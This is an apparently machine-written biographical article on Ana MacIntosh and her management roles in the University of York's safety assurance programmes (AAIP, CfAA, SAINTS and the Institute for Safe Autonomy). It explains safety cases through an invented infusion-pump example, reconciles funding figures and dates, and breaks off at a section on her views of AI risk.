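# Ana MacIntosh: career in the University of York's safety assurance programmes

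## Who is Ana MacIntosh, and what did she do before York?

Dr Ana MacIntosh runs large research programmes at the University of York, in England, on the safety of robots, artificial intelligence and other autonomous systems, meaning machines or programs that make decisions people would otherwise make. She is Director of Strategic Programmes at the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA), which York launched in 2024. Since April 2025, as she explained in the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025), she has also been Co-Director of the Institute for Safe Autonomy, the research institute and laboratory building that houses the centre. She also directs operations and looks after partnerships at SAINTS, a publicly funded centre that trains doctoral students in the safety of AI. From 2018 to 2024 she led the delivery of the CfAA's predecessor, the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP).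 She manages and organises research but no longer does any herself, and her doctorate is in a subject not closely related to robotics.

### Safety assurance and the safety case

York's programmes all involve safety assurance, the work of using argument and evidence to give justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Long (2026), a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that designers have to convince themselves that their system is safe, and then convince everyone else with a stake in it. They do this from the beginning of development until the system goes out of service.

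The first step is to define what the argument is about, which Long describes as drawing a system boundary. The parts of the world that the designer is responsible for, usually those the designer controls, go inside the boundary, and the rest counts as environment. A boundary that is too narrow leaves some risks with nobody responsible for them, while one that is too wide makes the designer responsible for things no designer could control. The designer also states the conditions under which the system is meant to work, which engineers call the operational design domain. Showing that a car is safe on a dry motorway, for example, does not show that it is safe on a farm track. Assurance of this kind usually covers intended use but not deliberate attack.

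The main product of the work is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a given setting. Several industries routinely use safety cases. HSSIB, the national body that investigates patient safety in England, describes them in its *Investigation report* as a "standard and widely accepted" way for the National Health Service to show that it has considered safety when it buys equipment.

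An infusion pump delivers medication into a patient's body, normally at a rate set by a nurse. Suppose a manufacturer builds one that reads the patient's blood pressure every minute from a line in an artery, then raises or lowers the flow of a drug that keeps the pressure up. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* describes a real project on highly automated infusion in intensive care, where staff routinely make errors in preparing and giving intravenous drugs. The project investigated what assurance patients, staff and regulators need, and how well existing methods could supply it.

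The safety case for the invented pump would open with a claim that has to be narrow. "The pump is safe" is too broad. "The pump is acceptably safe for giving this drug to adults in intensive care who have an arterial line, with a trained nurse on the ward" is closer. Without the arterial line, the pump has nothing reliable to read, and a children's ward would need a separate claim.

The argument then breaks the claim into parts small enough to check. The pump could give too much or too little of the drug, act on a false reading because the patient has rolled onto the line, or sound an alarm that nobody understands. For each hazard, the argument needs a safeguard and a reason why that safeguard is enough. To prevent an overdose, designers might fit a separate limiter that caps the flow and that the dosing software cannot override. To guard against false readings, they might have the pump compare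 each reading with the last few and, if the jump is implausible, hold the current rate and call the nurse. Understanding the alarm is partly a matter of training, so designers need to ask the people who will use the pump. The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements*, guidance for developers, uses an autonomous infusion pump as its example of how simulations or interviews with these users can produce training requirements.

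The evidence goes under each step of the argument: bench measurements of flow, tests in which engineers try to push the limiter past its cap, runs on simulated patients, and trials with nurses. This layout helps a sceptic find the weak step. For instance, bench tests may show beyond doubt that the limiter holds at its cap, but they are of little use if somebody on the ward has set the cap too high. So the case needs another step about who may change the limits and how. HSSIB's investigators raised a very similar point about real "smart" pumps, which store a list of drugs and their dose limits, called a drug library. They wanted the safety case to specify how the hospital controls that library.

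So far, an engineer could have written the dosing rule by hand. If the software instead learned the rule from the records of several thousand past patients, every part of the safety case would get harder.

The first problem is with the claim. Developers often use machine learning because nobody can write down the full rule, so there is no complete statement of the right dose to check the pump against. They have to use the records instead, including any habits and mistakes of the clinicians who made them. The conditions on the claim are also harder to state, because it should cover only patients who resemble those in the records, and resemblance is hard to define when each patient has dozens of measurements.

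Safety engineers have traditionally looked for failures, such as a valve that sticks or a sensor that drifts. But a learned dosing rule can produce a dangerous dose when nothing is broken, because the patient differs from earlier patients in some way that matters. *Introduction to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* (Kelly, 2018), a set of slides from the AAIP's first year, lists the assurance of normal functions as an unsolved problem because it differs from the traditional focus on failure. It also lists the problem of getting enough visibility of what a system has learnt to assure its safety.

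Suppose the developers run 3,000 independent dosing decisions on simulated patients and see no dangerous one. If the true rate of dangerous decisions is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p) to the power of 3,000, which is about 5 per cent when p is one in a thousand. The developers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand. But a pump that decides every minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a rate of one in a thousand would mean more than one dangerous decision per patient per day. Even this bound holds only if the simulated patients are a fair sample of the real ones. Engineers can fill much of the gap by reasoning about the rule itself if they can read it, but a learned rule gives them much less to reason about.

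The problem is even worse if the pump keeps learning on the ward, because the tests then describe an earlier version of it. In the slides, Kelly states flatly that classical safety processes cannot address learning in operation, but leaves open whether all the safety reasoning can be done beforehand or has to continue while the system runs.

Designers can partly solve this problem by putting the limiter outside the learned software, so that the argument about gross overdose no longer depends on what the software learned. This doesn't prevent underdosing, because a cap can't make the pump give a drug, and a compulsory minimum dose would endanger a patient who needs none.

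People disagree about how far these methods extend. Long thinks it isn't clear how to apply them to highly capable AI, or whether they work there, because anyone who tries runs into unsolved scientific questions. A pump with one drug and one sensor is far less capable than that, and most people could at least agree on the boundary between the pump and the ward.

### From tissue engineering to robotics

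In *Meet Dr Ana MacIntosh* (University of York, 2024), an interview for the SAINTS blog, MacIntosh said her background and PhD are in tissue engineering. She described the field as combining engineered material structures with biological cells to try to create new living tissue that can repair damage.

Typically, researchers make a scaffold, a porous structure in roughly the shape they want, from a material the body will tolerate. They seed it with cells and keep it in a bioreactor, a vessel that supplies nutrients and may also stretch or squeeze the growing tissue as the body would. If things go well, the cells multiply and build new tissue, and in many designs the scaffold slowly breaks down as they do. The University of Queensland's *Research Themes* lists grafts, testing treatments and cellular agriculture (growing animal products from cells) among the possible uses of such tissue.

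The knee shows why surgeons would like it to work, and why it is difficult. To rebuild a torn anterior cruciate ligament, one of the main ligaments that steady the joint, they generally use tendon from the patient's own hamstring or tissue from a donor. Both are in limited supply, and taking the patient's tendon does harm at the place it came from. An engineered ligament would avoid this, but it has to bear heavy, repeated tension while new ligament forms inside it and bone grows onto its ends. According to the 2023 paper *Could an Anterior Cruciate Ligament Be Tissue-Engineered from Silk?*, researchers had tried many approaches and none had yet reached the clinic. A material strong enough for the load is no use if cells will not live on it, so the materials scientist and the cell biologist cannot work separately and hand over at the end. (The ligament is only an illustration of the field.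 York's pages do not say what tissue MacIntosh worked on, and they give neither the university that awarded her doctorate nor the year.)

In 2025 the University of York asked MacIntosh how her leadership background in robotics had shaped her approach to the CfAA. She went back to her PhD, which "straddled disciplines" and, she said, formed her style of leading. She described excellent fundamental research that nobody could put into practice because the people who did it had not framed it in the right way. She thinks specialists should explain their work clearly but thoroughly, without assuming that others understand it. She also thinks a group should know where its expertise ends, and sometimes find a good collaborator instead of trying to become expert in everything. In the 2024 interview she said of working between disciplines that it is rewarding to bring specialist knowledge to a group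 and humbling to find out what one doesn't know.

All of this is her own recollection, from her employer's news page and blog, and it can't show that the PhD made her lead in this way. But her account fits the work she went into. Writing the safety case for even the invented pump takes a clinician, a software engineer and someone who understands how tired nurses respond to alarms.

She dates her move into robotics and autonomous systems to 2014. Consistent with this, she said in the interview the university published in October 2024 that she had worked in robotics, autonomy and AI for over ten years. She also said that she no longer carries out research. There is no record of when she stopped, but according to her official CfAA biography on the University of York's *Our team* page, she has spent ten years in leadership positions in the field. That is about as long as she has worked in it,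 so she seems to have entered on the management side.

It is unclear where she did this between 2014 and her arrival at York. The CfAA biography mentions a background across science, engineering and medicine, and "a number of management and leadership roles" in which she argued for collaborative and multidisciplinary working. Neither it nor the shorter biography on *Our people*, the University of York's staff page for the Institute for Safe Autonomy, gives an employer or job title from before York. Both refer to strategic partnerships with major organisations in the private and public sectors but do not name them. The CfAA page gives several of her colleagues' earlier employers, such as Bosch, BAE Systems and the National Physical Laboratory, so the omission is not simply the university's habit. Roughly four years of her career in robotics, and everything between her doctorate and 2014, are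 therefore known only in outline.

Her interviews also differ slightly on when her connection with York began. In the 2025 interview she said that she joined the university in 2018 to lead the setup and delivery of the AAIP. Other records fit that date. The programme's contract ran from January 2018, Kelly listed her in the programme team that September, and according to her CfAA biography she led delivery from 2018. But in the 2024 interview she said that she had been involved with initiatives at York "since 2017". In both interviews she cited more than £75 million of investment in safe autonomy, but she counted it from 2017 in one and from 2018 in the other, and did not explain the difference. The better date for her appointment is 2018, because she says she joined that year and her biography supports it. The 2017 date comes from a single sentence about involvement, which does not mention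 a post.

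## What did she do in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme?

MacIntosh set up the AAIP and ran it for about six years. She commissioned research from outside organisations, managed the portfolio, developed partnerships and led the staff. John McDermid, a York professor of software engineering, was the programme's director and produced its technical results with other researchers. During the same years, MacIntosh helped York win funding for a new laboratory building and represented the university in its design.

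### Origin, funding and dates

The programme began with Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering research and education. In October 2016 the Foundation published a review of robotics and autonomous systems. According to Process Industry Informer's *New Foresight Review On Robotics & Autonomous Systems*, the Foundation launched the review at its first international conference in London, and the review examined how these machines might affect the safety and performance of the infrastructure that modern society relies on. The reviewers found gaps in assurance and regulation, which Kelly, a York professor on the programme team, called "white spaces". Engineers were building the machines faster than anyone was working out how to show they were safe or what regulators should ask to see.

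The York programme was a response to that review. Its contract ran for five years from January 2018, with £10 million from the Foundation and about £2 million from York. York's share was for management and leadership, which describes MacIntosh's work, although Kelly did not specify whose salaries it covered. The programme officially launched on 5 July 2018. The University of York's *Launch of the Assuring Autonomy International Programme* lists speakers from the Foundation, from the main public funder of British engineering research, and from Ocado Technology, which builds warehouse robots.

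The programme's five years from January 2018 would have ended in December 2022, but it ran longer. In later slides, McDermid gave the closing date as "December 2022(3)", which looks like a one-year extension. The funder's news item, Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme publish 'A Year in Review'*, describes 2022 as the penultimate year, which makes 2023 the last full one. York announced the successor centre on 3 April 2024, according to the news list on the University of York's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. MacIntosh led delivery until 2024, according to her official biography, so the handover probably took place in the first months of that year.

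Lloyd's Register Foundation now lists the AAIP and its successor as one project. Its *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* lists a grant of £13.9 million for 2017 to 2028, without dividing it between the two. The 2017 start may explain why MacIntosh once counted York's investment in safe autonomy from that year, which was before she joined the university.

### How the programme worked

Kelly described an autonomous system as a loop of sensing its surroundings, interpreting them, deciding what to do and acting. The interpreting and deciding steps depend heavily on AI, and much of the research at York was about how to assure them. One early project was on deep reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Another was on safety cases that engineers would keep revising while a system was in use.

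The programme was never meant to do everything in York. Kelly said that it had neither the resources nor the expertise, and that other organisations were to carry out significant parts of it. They did so mainly through demonstrator projects, collaborations that tested assurance methods on a real application. Four of them presented their plans at the launch, and by September 2018 there were five:

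- Bristol Robotics Laboratory led a project on assistive robots in healthcare.
- Volvo Construction Equipment, in Sweden, was the industrial lead on construction machines that work together.
- Machining Centres Europe, in Italy, led one on robots that share factory work with people.
- The intensive care unit of a hospital in Derby was the base for the project on automated infusion pumps.
- Adelard, a British safety consultancy, led one on road vehicles, with the vehicles themselves in Japan.

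The programme valued these five demonstrators at £2.2 million, an average of £440,000 each. It had 14 active in 2020 and 18 in 2021, and the University of York gives a total of 26 over the programme's life. At the 2018 average, 26 projects would have cost £11.4 million, which is more than the Foundation contributed, so either the later ones were smaller or the early figure included money from the partners.

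Kelly called this way of working "bottom up". The team would start with a system such as a pump or a digger, solve its assurance problems, and then look for what applied more generally. Every part of the programme was supposed to use or add to an online collection of guidance called the Body of Knowledge. The infusion-pump example of how to validate safety requirements comes from this collection.

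The team drew up a list of 14 "critical barriers to assurance" to organise the work. These included the use of simulation, accident investigation, how much risk people will accept, and handover, when a machine passes control to a person. Handover shows why a shared collection made sense. A car that returns control to a driver who has not been watching the road poses much the same problem as a pump that hands control to a nurse who is at another bed. If one project finds out how much warning a person needs, the other can start from that answer, though it may not carry over, since a driver has seconds and a nurse may have minutes. The team also listed "cross-domain usage" as a barrier.

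Another reason to look beyond York was that some fields need one global solution instead of a separate one for each country. Kelly gave shipping as the clear example. A crewless cargo ship that satisfied only the British authorities would be of little use. The programme therefore joined a European doctoral network with institutes in Kaiserslautern, Toulouse and Leuven, in which every student had supervisors at two institutions. In Britain, it worked on safety in a feasibility study with Harper Adams, an agricultural university, on a combine harvester and tractor that would bring in a crop autonomously.

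Training started more slowly. In September 2018 the team was still recruiting for it and working out what a master's course should contain. The first training it offered was awareness sessions for senior staff. Mark Nicholson, an academic on the team, later developed what the University of York calls the world's first master's module on the safety assurance of robotics and autonomous systems. He has also taught short courses to NHS staff, BAE Systems and the British agencies that certify vehicles and oversee shipping.

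The programme also appointed Fellows, outside specialists who worked with the York team. MacIntosh later revived the scheme at the CfAA. In her 2025 interview with the University of York, she said that Fellows help to refine which problems the researchers should address and check the work against their own fields, and called them the "first line" against working in an echo chamber. She also said that the AAIP's designers meant it to be "radically different" from other research initiatives. Many programmes have fellows and training, but York also planned to hand much of the work under its large grant to hospitals and manufacturers, which was less common.

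### One demonstrator: robots that help people move

The Bristol project began with the question of how engineers can find the hazards of a physical assistance robot before it hurts someone.

Task analysis is one established approach. Engineers divide a job into steps and ask what could go wrong at each. Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman out of her armchair. It approaches, offers a support, waits for her to grip it, rises with her and lets go. An engineer working through those steps would soon see that the robot might let go before she has her balance. The engineer would probably not think of the cat asleep behind the wheels, or the grandson who swings on the robot's arm, because neither is part of the task.

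The Bristol team therefore also used Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis, which starts from the robot's surroundings instead of its task. Analysts list what the robot could meet there, including people and animals, and ask what might happen at each encounter. The method is limited by the list, which can't cover everything in a home, but it directs analysts to accidents that the task alone would not suggest. According to the University of York's *Assistive robots in healthcare*, the team showed a poster on the work at a British safety conference in February 2020 and gave a tutorial on the survey method at the European Robotics Forum in Malaga the next month.

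The team then worked with an allied health professional, a clinician who is neither a doctor nor a nurse, to write a survey on what extra knowledge and training health and care staff would need to work alongside such robots, and what worried them about safety. The researchers planned to use the answers in the first draft of an industry safety standard for assistive robots.

A question about one type of robot led to a method for finding hazards that other engineers could learn, and to groundwork for a standard. Neither shows that a particular robot is safe. A draft standard is also an early step, because a committee has to agree on the text and manufacturers have to follow it.

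### AMLAS and SACE

The programme's best-known products are two sets of guidance on how to build a safety case. Older safety procedures assume that engineers know where the system ends, can specify exactly how it behaves and can assess the environment it works in. McDermid noted in his slides that engineers can't take any of this for granted with machine learning.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component. It takes developers through six stages, from setting the component's safety requirements in context, through training data and learning, to testing and deployment. At each stage, they produce evidence and fit it into a ready-made argument pattern. Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson, Chiara Picardi, Yan Jia, Radu Calinescu and Ibrahim Habli published it in 2021. All six were in the team that Kelly listed in 2018.

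Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole machine in its surroundings. Developers define where the system will operate, identify the situations in which it could cause harm, and show that its design keeps it safe in those situations, including when it operates outside the conditions they planned for. Hawkins, Matt Osborne, Mike Parsons, Nicholson, McDermid and Habli published it in 2022.

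In the infusion pump example, AMLAS would apply to the dosing rule that the software learned from patient records. SACE would apply to the pump on the ward, including its limiter, its alarms and the nurses who use it. A developer needs both, because an accurate dosing rule does not help a patient whose line has come loose.

In *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance*, Lloyd's Register Foundation called SACE the first methodology to define a detailed process for creating a safety case for an autonomous system. It has also said that people around the world have accessed the centre's guidance. The foundation funded the work, so neither statement is independent, and accessing the guidance doesn't mean using it to build a product. MacIntosh is not an author of either set of guidance.

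### Her job, and McDermid's

McDermid brought scientific standing to the programme. He became a professor at York in 1987, according to his Live Science author profile, *John McDermid*. The University of York dates his first work on AI-controlled systems to the early 2000s, when he studied neural networks for Rolls-Royce engine control and adaptive flight control for NASA. He has supervised around 40 doctoral students and published almost 500 papers and books. He has also been a non-executive director of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and has advised the government on self-driving vehicles. Under him, Habli co-led the research, according to the University of York's *Project team*, and Calinescu was a technical co-lead.

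MacIntosh had "strategic and operational responsibility" for delivering the programme, according to a February 2020 speaker's biography on the page for the University of York's *YorRobots Exhibition*, a day of talks for staff and industry. Her later official biography adds that she managed a large portfolio of collaborative research and sub-awards.

A sub-award is part of a grant that the holder passes on to another organisation. The holder normally remains answerable to the original funder for how that organisation spends the money, which creates much of the work. Somebody has to write the call for proposals, find reviewers, and draw up contracts with the winners. The contracts have to specify who owns the results and what the partners may publish. Publication could be a delicate matter in a programme built around freely available guidance, since a manufacturer may be happy to test a method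 on its machines but much less happy to publish how they failed. Once the work starts, somebody has to check progress, release payments, and decide what to do if a hospital falls six months behind.

These jobs also overlapped. In September 2018, when the programme was about eight months old, Kelly reported that the contracts for the first five demonstrators were still being finalised and that the second call for projects had just closed. It is unclear how much of this work MacIntosh did herself and how much she left to her staff, or how she and McDermid divided decisions such as which proposals to fund.

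In 2025 she told the University of York that a flexible grant from the Foundation, which let the group take up short-term opportunities, had been a "game-changer". Under a more rigid grant, a manager who hears of a promising partner halfway through the year may have to wait for the next funding call.

Her exact job title in these years is uncertain. According to the 2020 biography, she "manages" the AAIP, but it gives no title, and her present one, Director of Strategic Programmes, is at the CfAA. According to the programme's review of 2018, its unnamed "Programme Manager" spoke on a panel in Washington that December. MacIntosh is the obvious candidate, but without evidence that she held that title, the panel cannot safely be counted among her public appearances.

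According to the same biography, she "established and managed Sheffield Robotics", a large research institute, before she came to York. The biography gives no dates, but the role fits her own statement that she had worked in robotics since 2014. It also mentions earlier technical and management positions.

### Talks

At the YorRobots event on 28 February 2020, MacIntosh had a fifteen-minute slot titled "Safe Robotics and Autonomous Systems at York". In her summary, she argued that people will benefit from these systems only if they can be confident that the systems are safe, and she presented the AAIP and the planned Institute for Safe Autonomy as York's two main efforts to that end. Her talk covered the university's work as a whole, while most of the other York speakers presented their own research, on subjects such as robot evolution and how drivers read each other's intentions.

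A few months earlier, she had been due to speak to a larger audience at the Foundation's international safety conference, held in London on 9 and 10 October 2019. The University of York's *Engineering a Safer World* (2019), published a month beforehand, announced her as a speaker but did not give her subject.

Researchers presented at the more technical events. Picardi was to present with colleagues from Bristol Robotics Laboratory at a workshop on assistive robots in Malaga on 4 March 2020, according to the University of York's *Assuring Safety for Assistive Robots in Health and Social Care*. MacIntosh may have attended or helped to arrange the workshop, but York did not advertise her as a presenter.

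### The Institute for Safe Autonomy building

By early 2020 MacIntosh had a second large job, developing the Institute for Safe Autonomy (ISA). The University of York credits her with a "pivotal" part in securing the investment. She developed the case for it, then was the university's lead client for the building's design and construction.

The AAIP must have helped the case for investment in the building, since York could point to a running programme that had industrial partners and researchers who needed somewhere to test machines. Lloyd's Register Foundation also became a "keystone" funder of the institute, according to BLM Forum, a trade publication.

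The client in a construction project is the organisation that commissions the building, and a lead client represents it to the architects and contractors. Much of the job is turning researchers' plans for experiments into requirements that architects can use, such as floor loads, ceiling heights and power supplies. This was difficult for the ISA because it had to serve machines that work on the ground, under water and in the air, as well as laboratories for robotics and quantum communications. For example, a laser experiment may need a floor that barely vibrates, while a heavy robot in the next room shakes it, and fixing this is expensive once the concrete has set. According to York's biography of MacIntosh, she was responsible for making sure that the laboratories were fit for purpose, though it doesn't describe particular design decisions she made.

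In July 2021 York appointed Professor Miles Elsden as the institute's director, to oversee its development. The building, on the university's Campus East, was due to open later that year. It was to include a quantum laser laboratory and a rooftop test facility. Dr Ruth Boumphrey, the Foundation's chief executive, was to officially open it.

The facility's cost is less clear. The University of York's story about Elsden's appointment exists in two versions. *New director for £45m robotics research centre at York* (2021) gives the figure as £45 million, and the other version gives £15 million. MacIntosh's biography from the previous year gives £35 million for a "strategic initiative incorporating a new research facility". That wording suggests that the larger sums cover research and equipment as well as construction, so £15 million could be the price of the building alone. But BLM Forum applied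 the £45 million to the facility itself, and York did not explain the difference in either version.

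## What is her present role, and whom does she work with?

The University of York still listed MacIntosh as Co-Director of the ISA on 3 July 2026. On 13 August 2026, it still listed her as the CfAA's Director of Strategic Programmes and as Director of Operations and co-investigator of SAINTS.

### The Centre for Assuring Autonomy

The CfAA launched in January 2024, according to the University of York's *The Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. It held a public launch event online on 8 March. York's notice for the event, *The future of safe and responsible autonomous systems*, lists MacIntosh as "interim" Director of Strategic Programmes. York had dropped "interim" from her title by May 2025, but it is unclear when the post became permanent.

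In November 2026 York still described the centre as a £10 million partnership with Lloyd's Register Foundation, but it is unclear how much of this was new money. The Foundation had already promised £10 million to the AAIP, and its grant for the AAIP and the CfAA together is £13.9 million. If these figures are right, only £3.9 million of the Foundation's money is left for the CfAA, and the rest of the £10 million must come from York or elsewhere. York and the Foundation may instead have kept using the AAIP's original figure.

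The CfAA kept the AAIP's main funder, its director and its free guidance, including AMLAS and SACE. The administrator, Chrysle Hudson, has also been there since January 2018. But the AAIP was a fixed-term programme built around demonstrators, on subjects ranging from construction machines to factory robots, while the CfAA has several funders and has to plan for its own survival. The CfAA gives priority to shipping, health and social care, and road vehicles, though it tries to write guidance that any industry can use. It has also moved towards newer kinds of AI. In April 2025 the University of York announced funding for the centre to study how frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could be used safely in fully autonomous driving.

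In May 2025 MacIntosh told the University of York that the centre had 11 academics, 15 postdoctoral researchers, 33 postgraduate researchers and 5 operations staff. More than half of these 64 people were students.

### Director of Strategic Programmes

According to her official biography, MacIntosh is responsible for the centre's strategic development, governance, finance, operations, communications, external partnerships, financial sustainability and policy engagement. She called the role unusual because it is both strategic and operational, and said she looks for duplicated effort and for colleagues with common interests who ought to meet.

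Having several funders makes the finances harder to manage. Suppose one grant pays two researchers until March and the next begins in October. Somebody has to notice the gap a year earlier, while there is still time to apply for more funding, and find six months of salary or lose two people who know the work.

Her staff include Bob French, the Research and Innovation Manager, who supports projects through grant set-up, contract negotiations, financial management and reporting, and Sara Thornhurst, who manages communications. MacIntosh therefore probably focuses more on priorities, relationships and money across the whole centre than on individual contracts.

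One example of the work she has to keep connected is a partnership with DNV, a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they meet them. In DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*, DNV and York announced a four-year, £750,000 project on ships that navigate with AI. Habli leads the York side, with Colin Paterson and Philippa Ryan. They will work out what such a ship has to do to be safe, turn these requirements into reusable patterns for safety cases, and test the patterns on AI navigation systems. DNV will check that the requirements are practical for ship operators and regulators.

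The project also supports two doctoral students at SAINTS, and it grew out of a visit that senior DNV staff made to the ISA. The agreement therefore involves all three organisations that MacIntosh helps to run, but DNV does not mention her. In May 2025 she said that the CfAA was finalising new industrial partnerships. She did not name them, and it is not known whether she was involved in the DNV agreement.

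The centre held its first symposium in York in 2025, and more than 100 people from industry, regulators and universities attended. According to the University of York's *From Innovation to Assurance* (2025), speakers from Britain's energy and nuclear regulators thought British law was well placed to deal with new technology because it sets goals instead of prescribing methods. Participants broadly agreed that engineers should not use AI to develop safety arguments, since the consequences of a failure are too serious. Such meetings are one way for a centre to engage with policy, which is among MacIntosh's duties, but York did not say who organised this one.

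In September 2026 the centre added another partner, announcing research on AI in vehicles with Keysight Technologies, which makes electronic test equipment (Awan, 2026, *Keysight and University of York partner on AI safety validation for SDVs*).

### SAINTS

SAINTS is a centre for doctoral training, a British arrangement in which PhD students enter in yearly cohorts and train together while doing their own research. Its full title refers to "lifelong safety assurance", which means showing that a system is safe for as long as people use it, not only when it enters service. This is difficult for systems like the infusion pump that keeps learning on the ward.

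The centre grew out of the AAIP, whose team had seen a need for more PhD graduates in the field, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of Safe AI experts*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national public research funder, announced the award in 2023 as part of £117 million for 12 centres, an average of £9.75 million each. MacIntosh's biography values SAINTS at £16.2 million, so unless York received much more than the other centres, that figure probably includes money from the university or its partners.

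Students come from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology, economics and other subjects. Those who can't program well enough take a course before the first year starts, and Paterson, the training lead, designs modules to give the whole cohort a common language. Each student writes a thesis of up to 80,000 words and can spend time working in industry. The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* describes the aim as preparing them for safety jobs in companies, regulators and the public sector, and for research.

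Their subjects go well beyond engineering. In *Why safe AI needs diversity*, Habli gives the example of Prenika Anand, who set out to study freedom from psychological harm. Her supervisors are an AI academic, a professor of mental health and a health scientist. Another student, Kim Littler, has an extra supervisor from Jaguar Land Rover. SAINTS offered 11 places in its first cohort, which started in the 2024/25 academic year, and 13 in its second.

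MacIntosh leads the professional services team that runs the centre day to day. In her 2024 interview with the University of York, she said that the team works with students from recruitment to graduation and keeps in touch with them afterwards. She called the centre "a complex organisational challenge" because it works differently from an ordinary York PhD. Recruitment alone takes more work than usual, because staff remove names, pronouns and previous institutions from the applications, and shortlisted candidates come to York for group discussions and an interview. A centre manager, Helen Poyer, and a coordinator, Alex Blundell-Joyce, joined in the summer of 2024, shortly before the first students.

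As lead for partnerships, MacIntosh also looks after a network of more than thirty companies, regulators, charities and government organisations. She has to arrange placements and sponsorship, tell partners about new research, and help those that want to recruit. One partner is NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. Sarah Dow, a research manager at NATS, explained in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that future control systems would increasingly use AI and that NATS would need people able to assure it. A small charity may instead want a student who can tell it whether a product is safe to buy.

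Her third title at SAINTS, co-investigator, makes her formally one of the people responsible for the grant, under its leader. Academics usually fill this role, but York gave it to her even though she no longer does research.

### Co-Director of the ISA

MacIntosh became Co-Director of the ISA in April 2025, alongside McDermid. The institute started with one director, Miles Elsden, whom Creative Destruction Lab's *Miles Elsden* describes as its first. York has not explained why the institute now has two directors or how they divide the job. The appointment put MacIntosh in charge of laboratories whose design she had overseen as client for the university.

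Both directors also lead the CfAA, which is only one of the groups in the building. This should make it easier to coordinate the two, but it could be awkward if the CfAA and another group wanted the same laboratory. MacIntosh has acknowledged a more general version of the problem, saying that she switches contexts all day and has to be careful not to "muddy the water" for her colleagues.

### Who does what

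Four people hold most of the senior posts across the three organisations:

| | CfAA | SAINTS | ISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana MacIntosh | Director of Strategic Programmes | Director of Operations, partnerships lead, co-investigator | Co-Director |
| John McDermid | Director | None listed | Co-Director |
| Ibrahim Habli | Research Director | Director | None listed |
| Simon Burton | Chair of Systems Safety and Business Lead | None listed | None listed |

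MacIntosh is the only one of the four with a leading post in all three. Habli directs research at the CfAA and is in overall charge of SAINTS, where MacIntosh handles operations. His PhD at York was on how to assure families of safety-critical products, and he often works with clinicians, lawyers and ethicists.

Burton's job is to help companies use the centre's research. He also has a York PhD, but he spent decades managing research and development in industry, including at DaimlerChrysler and Bosch, and then worked at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. He was writing for the AAIP's blog by 2021 and was in his present post by July 2024, according to the University of York's *Blog*. He led the development of an international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, so car makers have good reason to know him.

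The boundaries are less clear for partnerships and funding. McDermid told the University of York in December 2025 that his role includes finding collaborators, seeking large strategic grants and shaping policy on autonomous vehicles and ships. These all overlap with MacIntosh's duties, and Burton deals with industry too. A plausible division, though none of the three has described it this way, is that McDermid uses his standing with governments and major funders, Burton handles technical discussions with companies, and MacIntosh handles the terms and budget and keeps each partner satisfied over the years.

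### The £75 million

MacIntosh has twice cited a figure of more than £75 million for safe autonomy at York, and both times she described it as a shared result. In 2024 she credited it to initiatives she had "been involved with", and in 2025 she said that "my colleagues and I" had secured it.

She has not published a breakdown of the funding, but she has said it includes internships, PhD scholarships, industrial projects, multi-year research programmes, major gifts, and capital for the ISA's facilities. The largest known amounts give a rough reconstruction. The AAIP accounts for £12 million and SAINTS for £16.2 million. The University of York has called the ISA a £45 million facility, which brings the sum to £73.2 million. The Foundation's listed grant is £3.9 million more than its original £10 million, and adding that difference gives £77.1 million.

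This fits her figure well, but the match depends heavily on the amount used for the ISA building. With York's lower figure of £15 million, the total is only £47.1 million, and smaller awards would have to supply nearly £28 million. Some money could also be counted twice, because the Foundation helped to pay for both the ISA and the AAIP. Not all of the money came from outside, since £2 million of the AAIP's budget was York's own.

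Her two starting dates, 2017 and 2018, may make little difference to the total, because the University of York announced the £12 million for the AAIP in 2017, shortly before the contract began, and a count from either date could include it. The date matters more for what she can claim, because she joined York in 2018 to set up a programme that was already funded. If the AAIP is part of the total, she delivered the work for that £12 million but probably did not win the funding.

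### How she works with funders and partners

MacIntosh says that no two of these investments have been alike, and she singles out the Foundation's flexible grant for praise. She also thinks the CfAA can now choose its partners carefully. They must be committed to the importance of safety, though they don't have to be experts in it. In 2025 she wanted more companies, regulators and policymakers, and a charity to work with on healthcare, vehicles or energy. Being selective makes sense for a small centre, which could waste a year on a company that only wanted to use York's name for publicity. But the companies least interested in safety, which may need the most help, are also the least likely to qualify.

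MacIntosh relies on the Fellows to guard against an echo chamber. By August 2026 the CfAA listed six, including Roger Rivett, formerly a safety expert at Jaguar Land Rover, Margaret Horton, who works on AI for medical diagnosis, and Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. The Fellows bring knowledge from several industries, but some have ties to York. Matt Osborne helped to write SACE, so he would be a poor choice to check whether it works. Bernard Twomey, a specialist in autonomous shipping, completed a PhD at York in 2025.

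MacIntosh sees the CfAA as a chance to do things differently from the wider university system, which she says has become "more risk-averse" and less able to respond to strategic opportunities. She gave no examples, but she mentioned changes in British university funding and said she had worked hard to give the group some resilience. Having many funders helps, because the centre can survive the loss of one. But each funder brings its own contract, deadlines and reports, and in 2025 the centre had five operations staff to deal with them.

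## What has she said about the risks of AI?

MacIntosh has said little in public about the risks of AI. Her known views come from two short interviews that her employer published on 29 October 2024 and 28 May 2025. In both, she answered a list of questions with no follow-ups.

### AI as a tool

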